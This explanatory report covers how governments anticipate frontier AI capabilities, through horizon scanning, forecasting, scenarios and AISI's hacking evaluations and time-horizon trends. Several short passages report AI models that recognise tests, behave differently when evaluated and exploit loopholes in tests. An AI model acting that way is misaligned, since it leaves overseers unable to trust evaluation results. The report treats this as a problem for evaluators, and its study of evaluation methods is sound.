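# How governments try to anticipate the capabilities of frontier AI

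## What governments try to foresee, and what an unknown unknown is

Governments use a range of methods to anticipate what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do next, because laws take years to pass, budgets run on fixed cycles, and a defence against a new kind of cyberattack is little use after the attack. Much of the British work dates from 2023, when the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit led to a recurring scientific assessment, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the policymaker's position as an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may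 leave people exposed.

### Models, capabilities and tests

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defines it as models that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. "General-purpose" excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. In 2023 the definition covered the models then behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but none of those versions would qualify now.

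Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its core abilities. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets to steer it towards particular tasks and ways of responding. Developers choose the data, computing power and training method, but they don't program each skill individually, so they have to find out afterwards what the model can do.

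A *capability* is something a model can do under test or in use, whether or not its makers intended it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation results depend heavily on conditions. Asking a model to reason step by step raises its scores on maths and logic problems, according to the UK government paper. Web browsers and calculators can also help, as can a "scaffold", a program that has the model draw up a plan and carry it out in stages. None of this takes much computing power. A poor score therefore shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, not that it cannot. Researchers and users often find capabilities that testing before release missed.

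That matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a dangerous capability appears, the company can restrict the model or switch it off, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Unexpected capabilities were one of four risk topics at Bletchley, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that delegates there distrusted open release for this reason. The cheap improvements just described increase the risk, since anyone who has a copy of the model can apply them.

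### Three things a government may not know

An official with a list of capabilities to worry about can still be ignorant in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

One unknown is when an anticipated capability will arrive. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which runs foresight work across British departments, spoke to more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The resulting paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025), named several things that future systems would need or might acquire, including better planning, more autonomy, and the ability to tell a test from real use, but gave no dates for them. When asked when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area, though definitions vary) might appear, the experts gave answers ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never.

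The list held up rather well. In 2023, AI agents, which are systems meant to pursue a goal through many steps without help, often got stuck in loops. By February 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with around 50% success. In March 2024, the figure was about four minutes, so task length rose about 180-fold in under two years. These figures are from the research organisation METR, as cited in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that models that distinguish tests from real use have also become more common. A reader of the 2023 paper would have known to look for both developments, but not how soon to expect them.

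In another kind of ignorance, officials know or can assume that a capability exists, but cannot tell what it will lead to. For example, two of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* assume the same level of technology, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and beats them at some. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new roles appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks, job losses are widespread and the profits largely go overseas. The difference comes from adoption, labour markets and international cooperation. A finance ministry with a perfect forecast of what AI could do in 2030 would still not know which of the two to budget for.

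*Unknown unknowns* are capabilities that nobody has put on the list. Every example has to come from the past, since naming a present one would list it. The usual example is arithmetic. Developers trained language models to predict text, and above a certain size some of the models could also add, subtract and multiply. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Some people consulted by the Government Office for Science raised a more basic objection, that many of these abilities fell within what one would expect of the model anyway, such as producing text.

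A list of capabilities with the single entry "produces text" would be complete in a sense, since that covers sums, computer code and instructions for making a poison, but it would give officials no reason to prepare for anything in particular. A useful list separates the possibilities that call for different decisions, and the record of predicting those is poor. The UK government paper referred to many capabilities that developers had not anticipated before training and that users often discovered only after release. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a model would gain from more computing power and data.

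### Where the vocabulary comes from

The oldest relevant distinction comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. The test is whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases. An insurer does not know whether a given house will burn down, but it knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand will, either by calculation or from past statistics. A nearly unique situation has no such group, so there is no frequency from which to estimate its probability.

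The next generation of AI models looks much more like Knight's uncertainty than like fire insurance. Knight also observed that people facing a single case tend to state their opinion as a probability anyway, and then feel about it as they would about any other odds. When an expert gives a 30% chance of some capability by a certain year, the number may be a sensible summary of the expert's judgement, but it is not a frequency.

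Knight was mostly concerned with outcomes that the decision-maker can describe, such as next year's demand for a product. He only briefly mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement.

Many policy analysts trace the later term *deep uncertainty* to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book on long-term policy by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, from the American research organisation RAND. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. This goes beyond Knight by adding disagreement about the model and about values. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science extends the term to cases where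 "even the range of possibilities" is unknown. The extension is useful, but the term then covers two different problems. Two experts may disagree about the odds of an event they can both describe, or neither may have thought of the event.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a briefing on 12 February 2002 (transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last group tends to be the difficult one.

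This classification is excellent, but it was a poor answer to the question. The reporter had just named the possibility, so it was at worst a known unknown, and another journalist in the room pointed out that the question had only been whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence. When asked whether Iraq was an unknown unknown, Rumsfeld declined to say. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. An engineered pathogen that someone designs with a chatbot's help may be unlikely, disputed or frightening, but it is not an unknown unknown, because it has been on official lists for years.

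### Why more data does not complete the list

Philosophers and economists use a more exact term, *unawareness*, for cases where a possibility is absent from the set an agent is considering, so the agent assigns it no probability at all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, prefer "limited awareness" and introduce it with a case based on Australian history.

A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep digging the plants up by hand. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the moth fails, she expects to have wasted some money. Her probabilities add up to one and her reasoning is consistent, but she has left out the possibility that the moth ignores the cactus and eats native plants instead.

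If feeding trials raise her confidence that the moth eats the cactus from 0.9 to 0.99, the new figures still give her no reason to consider the native plants. That disaster falls within the remaining 0.01, which she has labelled "wasted resources", and the plan now looks safer. In the real case, the moth did clear the cactus in the 1920s, but some other species that Australians brought in to control pests turned out badly.

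The standard rule for learning from evidence has the same limit. On learning E, a rational agent moves her probability for A to the old probability of A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

Every term on the right has to exist already. An unlisted possibility has no entry, so evidence cannot raise or lower its probability. This differs from a probability of zero, which would record a judgement that the possibility will not happen. An agency that tests models for help with virology and with hacking can run ten thousand more questions on each and learn a great deal about both. It may also find something else to add to the list, but that happens because a tester looks past the scores and notices something odd, which a larger question bank does not ensure.

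The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising the old probabilities when the list grows. The rule, called reverse Bayesianism and summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities the same. If the conservationist gives a newly noticed possibility 0.2, her 0.9 and 0.1 shrink to 0.72 and 0.08, which is still nine to one. Steele and Stefánsson are among the critics of the rule, and AI testing gives a reason to side with them. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model cannot do something dangerous, because it failed the test. It then occurs to her that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. This undermines her evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the ratio between her old probabilities should change.

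A person can also suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The philosopher Chloé de Canson argues that such a person should assign some probability to something she has not thought of, and the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest basing that probability on past surprises. Frontier AI has produced many surprises, so an entry for "something else" seems well justified. Such an entry may support a reserve fund, but it is too vague to help a health ministry choose which vaccine to buy.

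### What gets in the way of watching

Steele and Stefánsson treat awareness as relative to whoever is deciding. That person is aware of a possibility only if they could bring it into the decision at the time, without further research or reflection. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, scientists had already discovered the greenhouse effect, but the people choosing between water and coal did not know about it, so it played no part in their decision.

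Governments are often in that position with AI companies. Of the obstacles that the Government Office for Science set out in 2023, the first was private knowledge: developers may have a fair idea of what their next model will do and when, while outsiders have no access to it during development. Officials cannot simply take the companies' word for it either, since the firms have commercial reasons to keep interest in their technology high. The paper went on to list five wider barriers to monitoring:

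- The pace of development. GO-Science's own scenarios illustrate it: the office developed the first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and had a replacement out by June 2026.
- Secrecy about training data. Models do worse on questions reworded to differ from their training text, so a tester who does not know what that text contained cannot easily tell reasoning from recall.
- Disagreement among experts over how to measure progress. Surveys on when AI will reach some level have used different questions and definitions, which makes their results hard to compare.
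- Poor interpretability, meaning that people cannot read a model's abilities off its internal workings. Even the builders cannot fully explain them.
- Few evaluation tools. This barrier has if anything grown, because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

Disclosure laws could give governments some of the knowledge and training data that companies keep private, but they would do little for interpretability, because companies cannot disclose what they do not understand about their own models.

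### The methods in outline

Public bodies use five main methods to work on these problems. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. Testing measures current models, and analysts then project the trend. Forecasting collects people's probability estimates. Scenarios describe several possible futures that officials can use to try out a policy. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), outlines four scenarios for AI, from stalled to accelerated progress. Roundtables bring selected experts and officials together to talk. The bodies in the table are examples, and some use a method for technology in general, not only AI.

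| Method | Ignorance it can reduce | Public bodies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Unlisted capabilities, when an early sign puts one on the list | UK: GO-Science. US: Government Accountability Office. EU: Joint Research Centre. OECD: Strategic Foresight Unit |
| Testing and trend projection | Timing; unlisted capabilities only when testers notice something they were not scoring | UK: AI Security Institute. US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation. EU: AI Office. OECD: through its AI Capability Indicators |
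| Forecasting | Timing, and consequences that one can state precisely | UK: National Cyber Security Centre. US: Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. EU and OECD: as advisers to Bengio and colleagues, who draw on forecasts |
| Scenarios | Consequences | UK: GO-Science. US: National Intelligence Council. EU: Joint Research Centre. OECD: the four AI scenarios to 2030 |
| Roundtables | Consequences; unlisted capabilities when one participant knows of something the others do not | UK: government, at Bletchley Park. US: Senate, in its 2023 AI forums. EU: scientific panel under the AI Act. OECD: expert groups |

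## Scanning for early signs of new capabilities

Of the five methods, only horizon scanning is meant mainly to lengthen the list of possibilities. Scanners record early signs of change and pick out a few for officials to act on. Many of these signs are *weak signals*, early and ambiguous evidence that something new may be coming. For example, a hobbyist might post that a chatbot did something its developer never mentioned, which could turn out to be a new capability, a lucky run or a hoax.

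The idea comes from the business strategist Igor Ansoff, who was writing after the Arab oil embargo of the early 1970s had caught many large companies unprepared. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), Ansoff observed that most of these companies had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate surprises. A system that extends past trends gives little warning when a trend breaks. Ansoff proposed responding while the information was still vague, with small steps first and larger ones as it became clearer. For a government watching AI, a small step might be a call to the developer or a week of testing.

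Later writers have used the term so loosely that a literature review, *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, calls for a clearer definition. The review also covers "filters", the biases that can stop people from acting on a signal. Much of the procedure below is meant to weaken those filters.

### From a question to a reply

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, gives British officials a five-step method: recruit scanners, choose sources, collect scans, analyse them and write up the results. The method is meant for any policy area, so a team watching AI has to adapt parts of it.

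The team first agrees on a scoping question. In the Office's example, a team that asks about the future of the car is likely to miss changes it would notice if it asked about mobility. The Office also advises looking 10, 20 or more years ahead. That is too far for AI capabilities, because the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown so quickly. A health ministry might ask, "What could AI models let people do by the end of 2028 that would force us to change our plans?" This question sets a date and a decision-maker but leaves the capability open. If it named one, the scanners would be looking for something already on the list.

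Two or three people can organise the scan, starting with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds and dividing the sources among them. The Office suggests using earlier scans, academic papers, trade journals, headlines, blogs and social media, including material in other languages. For AI capabilities, six kinds of source are each worth a dedicated scanner.

| Source | What it may show early | Main weakness |
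|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New training methods; first successes on a task | Companies hold back commercially valuable work |
| Model releases | What users get a model to do in its first days | The model is already out |
| Patents | Where a firm is investing | Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing |
| Incident reports | Capabilities that surface through accident or misuse | Firms and victims may keep quiet |
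| Job advertisements | Work that a firm has not announced | A vacancy shows only an intention |
| Developers' documents | Test results and odd behaviour that staff noticed | The developer chooses what goes in |

Each scanner writes one page a week about one development, covering what it is, how it bears on the question and why it seems important. Ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. The Office's form for recording a signal, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), also has boxes for impact and certainty, each rated from 1 to 5, and for the time horizon, category and sources. A weak signal should score 1 or 2 for certainty almost by definition, so a team that selects pages for high certainty will discard the weak signals it was looking for.

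The organisers next merge duplicates and bring the entries to a similar level of detail. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, a 2017 scan, warned that a broad entry contains many narrower ones and tends to outscore them. For example, "AI and cybercrime" would outscore "a model finds and exploits a flaw in hospital software without help", although only the second gives a hospital something to prepare for.

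Then the team scores, discusses and votes. In the Office's version, the team holds a half-day workshop to place each item on a grid of likelihood against impact, consider whether the organisation already understands it, and pick perhaps four to eight for the report. The grid's drawback for AI is that people cannot say much about the likelihood of something they have only just noticed. The Office partly allows for this by telling teams to include some items with low probability and high impact. Scoring novelty and plausibility separately from impact would help more, since a plausible but familiar item needs a different response from a strange and doubtful one.

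The Office's method advises involving decision-makers from the start, but it ends with a written summary that nobody has to answer. A government could also name an official who must reply by a set date. The reply would say whether to act on each item, order tests, keep watching or drop it, and why.

### A biotechnology scan, round by round

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) is one of the best-documented published examples of how the scoring and voting work in practice. The scan had 38 participants from six continents, about half of them new since the 2017 scan. Each participant submitted two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact", and the organisers merged duplicates to leave 83.

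In the first vote, participants privately gave every issue a different score between 0 and 1,000 for novelty, plausibility and impact combined. They also noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people spread their scores widely and others bunch them together, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − that participant's average score) / that participant's standard deviation

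The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread. If two participants both average 500, but the first has a standard deviation of 50 and the second has one of 250, a 600 from the first gives a z-score of 2 and a 900 from the second gives 1.6, so the 600 is the stronger endorsement. The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and kept the top 41.

Twenty-five of the participants then met in Cambridge in October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and its proposer waited until three other people had spoken. After each discussion, the participants scored the issue again, still anonymously. The final list had 20 unranked issues in three time bands.

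The ranking changed a lot in the second vote. Eleven of the final 20, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues credit the discussion with shifting people's views. That is probably right, but 13 of the original 38 were absent, so some of the change may reflect who was voting. The new ranking is also not necessarily better than the first.

The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues. The two proposed nine, of which four reached the final list, compared with about one expected from two ordinary participants. This is a small sample, but a government team could copy the method easily and at almost no cost.

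The scan was less successful at finding unknown unknowns, because it mostly selected issues that many specialists already knew about. On average, about 70% of participants had already heard of each shortlisted issue, and 69% had heard of each issue on the final list. Such a list can still be useful to a government, because ministers may be unaware of an issue that most bioengineers know about. For instance, one entry was the use of machine learning to help design new proteins, for medicines but potentially also for more lethal agents. Officials who scanned only AI journals might have missed it.

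The timing in these scans can be far off. Participants in the 2017 scan listed vaccine and treatment "platforms" that developers could adapt to a new pandemic, but placed them more than ten years away. Within three years, developers were using such platforms to make COVID-19 vaccines.

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same procedure to AI that enhances soldiers' performance. Its 33 participants proposed 62 issues and narrowed them to 12, including hackable brain implants and the use of AI in war games. To keep the entries comparable, the organisers asked for specific issues and gave "artificial general intelligence" as an example of a topic too broad to submit. However, the participants later concluded that the timing of several issues depended partly on how general AI developed. Asking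 for specific issues is sensible, but in this field it can exclude a development that affects several others. Organisers could avoid this by asking for particular things that a more general model would make possible.

The workshop took place in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, but the paper didn't come out until December 2025. Journal publication is too slow for warning a government about AI, however good the scan is.

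### Scanning units in Singapore, Canada and Britain

A permanent unit can pass on a signal in days. Singapore's government launched a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004 to complement its scenario planning, according to *Thinking About the Future* (2010) in the civil service journal ETHOS. In 2009 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures, whose remit included possible blind spots, as the centre recounts in *Who We Are*. The centre's founder, Peter Ho, attributed this to a series of shocks in *Revealed*, on the news site GovInsider: the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the discovery of a terrorist network in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003.

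The centre looks for small or local innovations and disruptions that could spread, as its staff explain in *Strategic foresight*, on the public-service site Apolitical. They group these signals into clusters, discuss what the clusters might mean and rank them with colleagues from outside the centre. The centre's *Honing Our Edge* describes how it uses some clusters to start research projects and others to alert teams elsewhere in government. Officials also work at the centre for a time before moving to other departments, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The centre's scans therefore have readers in those departments who know what a weak signal is and that it is limited evidence.

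Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight body, has relied more on a large survey. For *Disruptions on the Horizon*, it asked around 500 people to rate 35 possible disruptions for likelihood, impact and timing, and to say which would make others more likely. Its staff compiled the list from published literature, interviews, workshops and their own foresight work, according to a government answer to a parliamentary question on openparliament.ca. The American broadcaster KION reported that "Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth and was expected in six years.

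The survey shows what worries a large group of informed people, but they rated a fixed list of 35 items, so it could not identify new ones. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review by ecologists, similarly argues that surveys of hot topics in their field are not in themselves horizon scanning. "Runs wild" is also too vague to help any department decide what to do. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) is closer to what a department needs because it sets out ten insights and asks readers which assumptions about AI they should question before making decisions.

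In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has automated much of the reading. Its analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month and found about 1% of them useful. Software now sorts more than 300,000 a month. It groups papers by topic, looks for those with few links to the rest, filters by date and over 200 key phrases, and uses language models to assess documents against set criteria. The analysts' hit rate has risen to as much as 40%, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*.

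That saves analysts a lot of time, but a hit rate covers only the articles that people go on to read, so it doesn't show how many useful ones the software rejected. A phrase filter is also likely to miss anything that does not have a name yet. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that experts can identify such things and can know of work that is not yet online. One easy check is to read a random sample of the rejects. If analysts read 500 and found five useful ones, about 1% of the rejects would be useful, or some 3,000 in every 300,000.

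### Estimating what a scan missed

Teams of human scanners don't leave a set of rejected items to sample, but they can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two searches cover the same ground, and the overlap between them is used to estimate the total. The following numbers are illustrative.

Two teams scan for new AI capabilities without talking to each other. Team A finds 40 signals, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 12 of Team B's 30 signals, or 40%. If Team B's finds are a fair sample of everything there was to find, then Team A found about 40% of that too. Its 40 signals are 40% of 100. The general formula is:

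estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different signals, so they missed about 42.

The estimate is rough even if the teams are fully independent. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 9 or 15, giving a total of 133 or 80. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same signal, since looser matching increases the overlap and lowers the total.

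The more serious problem is that real teams are not independent, because they read many of the same newsletters and follow the same researchers. Suppose there are 200 signals, 100 in sources that both teams read and 100 in sources that neither reads. The teams could search the first hundred independently, get the results above, and estimate a total of 100. They would then believe they had missed 42 signals when they had missed 142.

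Shared assumptions similarly make two teams look more thorough than teams that think differently. If both teams think a certain kind of result is important, they will both pick it up, and if they both think hobbyists' posts are worthless, they will both ignore them. Suppose this raises the overlap from 12 to 20 while each team still finds as many signals as before. The estimated total drops to 60, of which the teams have found 50, so they seem to have missed only ten.

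AI tools may make this worse. Most of the 167 foresight experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* (2025) now use AI in their work, and two teams that ask the same model where to look are no longer fully independent. The opposite error occurs if the organisers give the teams different sources to avoid duplication, because this alone shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The teams should get the same question, choose their own sources, and not compare notes until the end.

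The formula estimates only how many signals there are of the kind these teams record, so it leaves out signals that no team could recognise. Before anyone had thought that a model might behave differently under test, a scanner who read a transcript of a model remarking on being tested might have taken the remark for a joke. A second scanner with the same background would probably have done the same, so the remark would have been missing from both lists and from the estimated 42. The result is best treated as a rough minimum. A high estimate of missed signals is a good reason to keep scanning, but a low one is weak evidence that the scan is complete.

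### Where scans go wrong

Hype gets into scans easily, because scanners have to accept weak evidence and developers have commercial reasons to supply it. The Government Office for Science tells scanners to go back to the original material, and cynics like those in Kemp's workshop also help. When a team records a signal, it can also write down what it would expect to see within three months if the capability were real. If an outside group cannot reproduce the result by then, the team drops the signal.

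Another common failure is a long list with no priorities. The UK government's *Prioritisation of future innovations*, a project on regulation, scored 151 groups of innovations on 12 measures and narrowed them to 44, still too many for most ministers to read about. Kemp and colleagues left their 20 issues unranked to avoid false precision, which is reasonable in a journal, but a department that can investigate only two of them has to choose. *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), from the environment department, Defra, describes a stricter limit. Defra's scanners collected signals daily, including from fringe subcultures, but wrote up only the six most novel each fortnight. They tagged each as an opportunity, a risk, a subject for research or just information.

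Some scans draw mostly on published work. The EU-funded project TechEthos began with over 100 documents from governments, think tanks and similar bodies, and its researchers identified about 150 families of technology in them, according to *Reviewing the Horizon Scan*. This method covers many technologies quickly, but only those that someone has already noticed. The Government Office for Science accepts that a "scan of scans" will inevitably be out of date. Kemp and colleagues consulted people as well as papers, but they acknowledge that industry was under-represented. In frontier AI that would be a severe gap, because the developers' staff are usually the first to see what a new model can do. A government scan needs to include interviews with them, preferably with a legal right to question them.

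Even a good scan achieves little if none of its readers has the power to act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, in *Introduction to Horizon Scanning* (2019), tells organisations to check before they start that someone is dealing with the obstacles to using the findings, and to rethink if not. Defra says that 556 staff engaged with the material from its own project and that various policy teams used it to inform their analysis, but it does not name a decision that changed. Some decisions may have changed, but such effects are hard to prove. Kemp and colleagues cite a stronger case, a scan of Antarctic science that later directed funding and policy.

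## Measuring current models and projecting the trend

Once a scan has put a capability on the list, officials need to know whether current models have it and how quickly they are improving. Testers can answer much of the first question by giving the models tasks. To answer the second, analysts compare the results of successive models and extend the trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's work on hacking shows how the method works and how soon a projection can go out of date.

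### How a government tests a model

Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models, so it may miss abilities that a little further training would bring out. It also tests models after release and shares its findings with developers and national security officials, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

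The testers then choose tasks. Question sets measure knowledge and are quick to mark. In longer tasks, the model must produce a piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, or act over many steps in a simulated computer network. For hacking, AISI has a suite of 96 "narrow" tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need roughly one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten.

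A score of 60% on such a suite means little unless the testers know how people would score. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. For its biology questions, it recruited people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38%, well below current models.

Next, the testers give the model tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and a scaffold through which it works. They also limit the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. This works like the time limit in an exam, and it also caps spending because developers charge by the token.

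A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI usually runs each task ten times. If the model succeeds three times, the task scores 0.3, and the overall result is the average across tasks. The margin of error depends on how many tasks there are:

standard error = standard deviation of the task scores / √(number of tasks)

If task scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average score on a suite of 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.04. For the eight hardest tasks, the standard error would be 0.14. A suite can therefore measure average performance well but give only a rough estimate of performance on the hardest tasks, which is usually what a government most wants to know.

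Testers also have to look at how the model got its score, because a model that refuses to hack a system gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems.

When a new model comes out, the testers repeat the whole process under conditions as close as possible to the previous ones. Small changes in method can greatly affect the results, as AISI noted when it ran a joint exercise with other governments' testers.

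### From scores to a time horizon

Average scores are a poor basis for projection because they cannot rise above 100%. The research organisation METR avoids this limit by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

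Suppose a model solves nearly all the tasks that take an expert a few minutes, half of those that take two hours and few that take a week. Analysts fit an S-shaped curve to results like these. One way to write it is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is therefore two hours at 50% success but 30 minutes at 80%, so anyone who quotes a time horizon without the success rate can mislead people by a factor of four.

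The analysts then plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every d months, its growth over t months is:

growth = 2^(t/d)

AISI acknowledges the method's obvious weakness, which is that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. But the method gives officials a unit they can understand, on a scale that isn't capped at 100%.

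### AISI's estimates for hacking

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. It published the figure that December as an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when "reasoning models" that work through a problem step by step began to appear. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives both figures. By then, two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially beaten both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

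Over 24 months, a doubling time of eight months gives 2^(24/8), or 8-fold growth, while one of 4.7 months gives 2^(24/4.7), or about 34-fold. For example, AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Two years of growth would take that to about two hours on the slower trend and nine hours on the faster one.

By the summer of 2026, the best models had reached roughly two hours with the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best hacking models of its day, so this comparison slightly overstates the speed of progress. Still, a department that had relied on the eight-month trend would have had far less time than it expected.

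Other estimates also depend on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

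| Estimate | Tasks | Measured from | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 2019 | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 2024 | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 53-fold |

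A difference of a few months in the doubling time greatly changes a two-year projection. Officials would do better to plan for the whole range of estimates and to project no more than a year ahead. Over one year, the two AISI figures give about 3-fold and 6-fold growth.

The February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Because its success rate has not begun to fall even on the longest tasks, the results can't show whether its true horizon is about 12 hours or much longer.

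### What a bigger budget reveals

AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time. In the summer of 2026 it varied the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising it to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

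AISI did not convert this into a new doubling time, and its blog listed no newer estimate by late November 2026. If the February trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, but this is only a rough guide because AISI fitted the two trends to different periods. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May.

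The token limit matters because longer tasks use more tokens. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the long tasks first, and those tasks determine the time horizon. The model solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when it had at least 10 million tokens.

The larger token budget is the better guide for planning defences, because many criminals could afford it. AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens, 40 times the old limit, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The old limit is still useful for comparing new models with old ones, so testers should report results at both limits.

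More tokens do not improve results on every task. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written. METR (2026) expects the returns from extra spending to diminish faster for AI agents than for people on most current tasks, though this could change.

Besides using more tokens, testers can improve a model's results with better scaffolds. AISI reported that on a public software test in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic scaffold.

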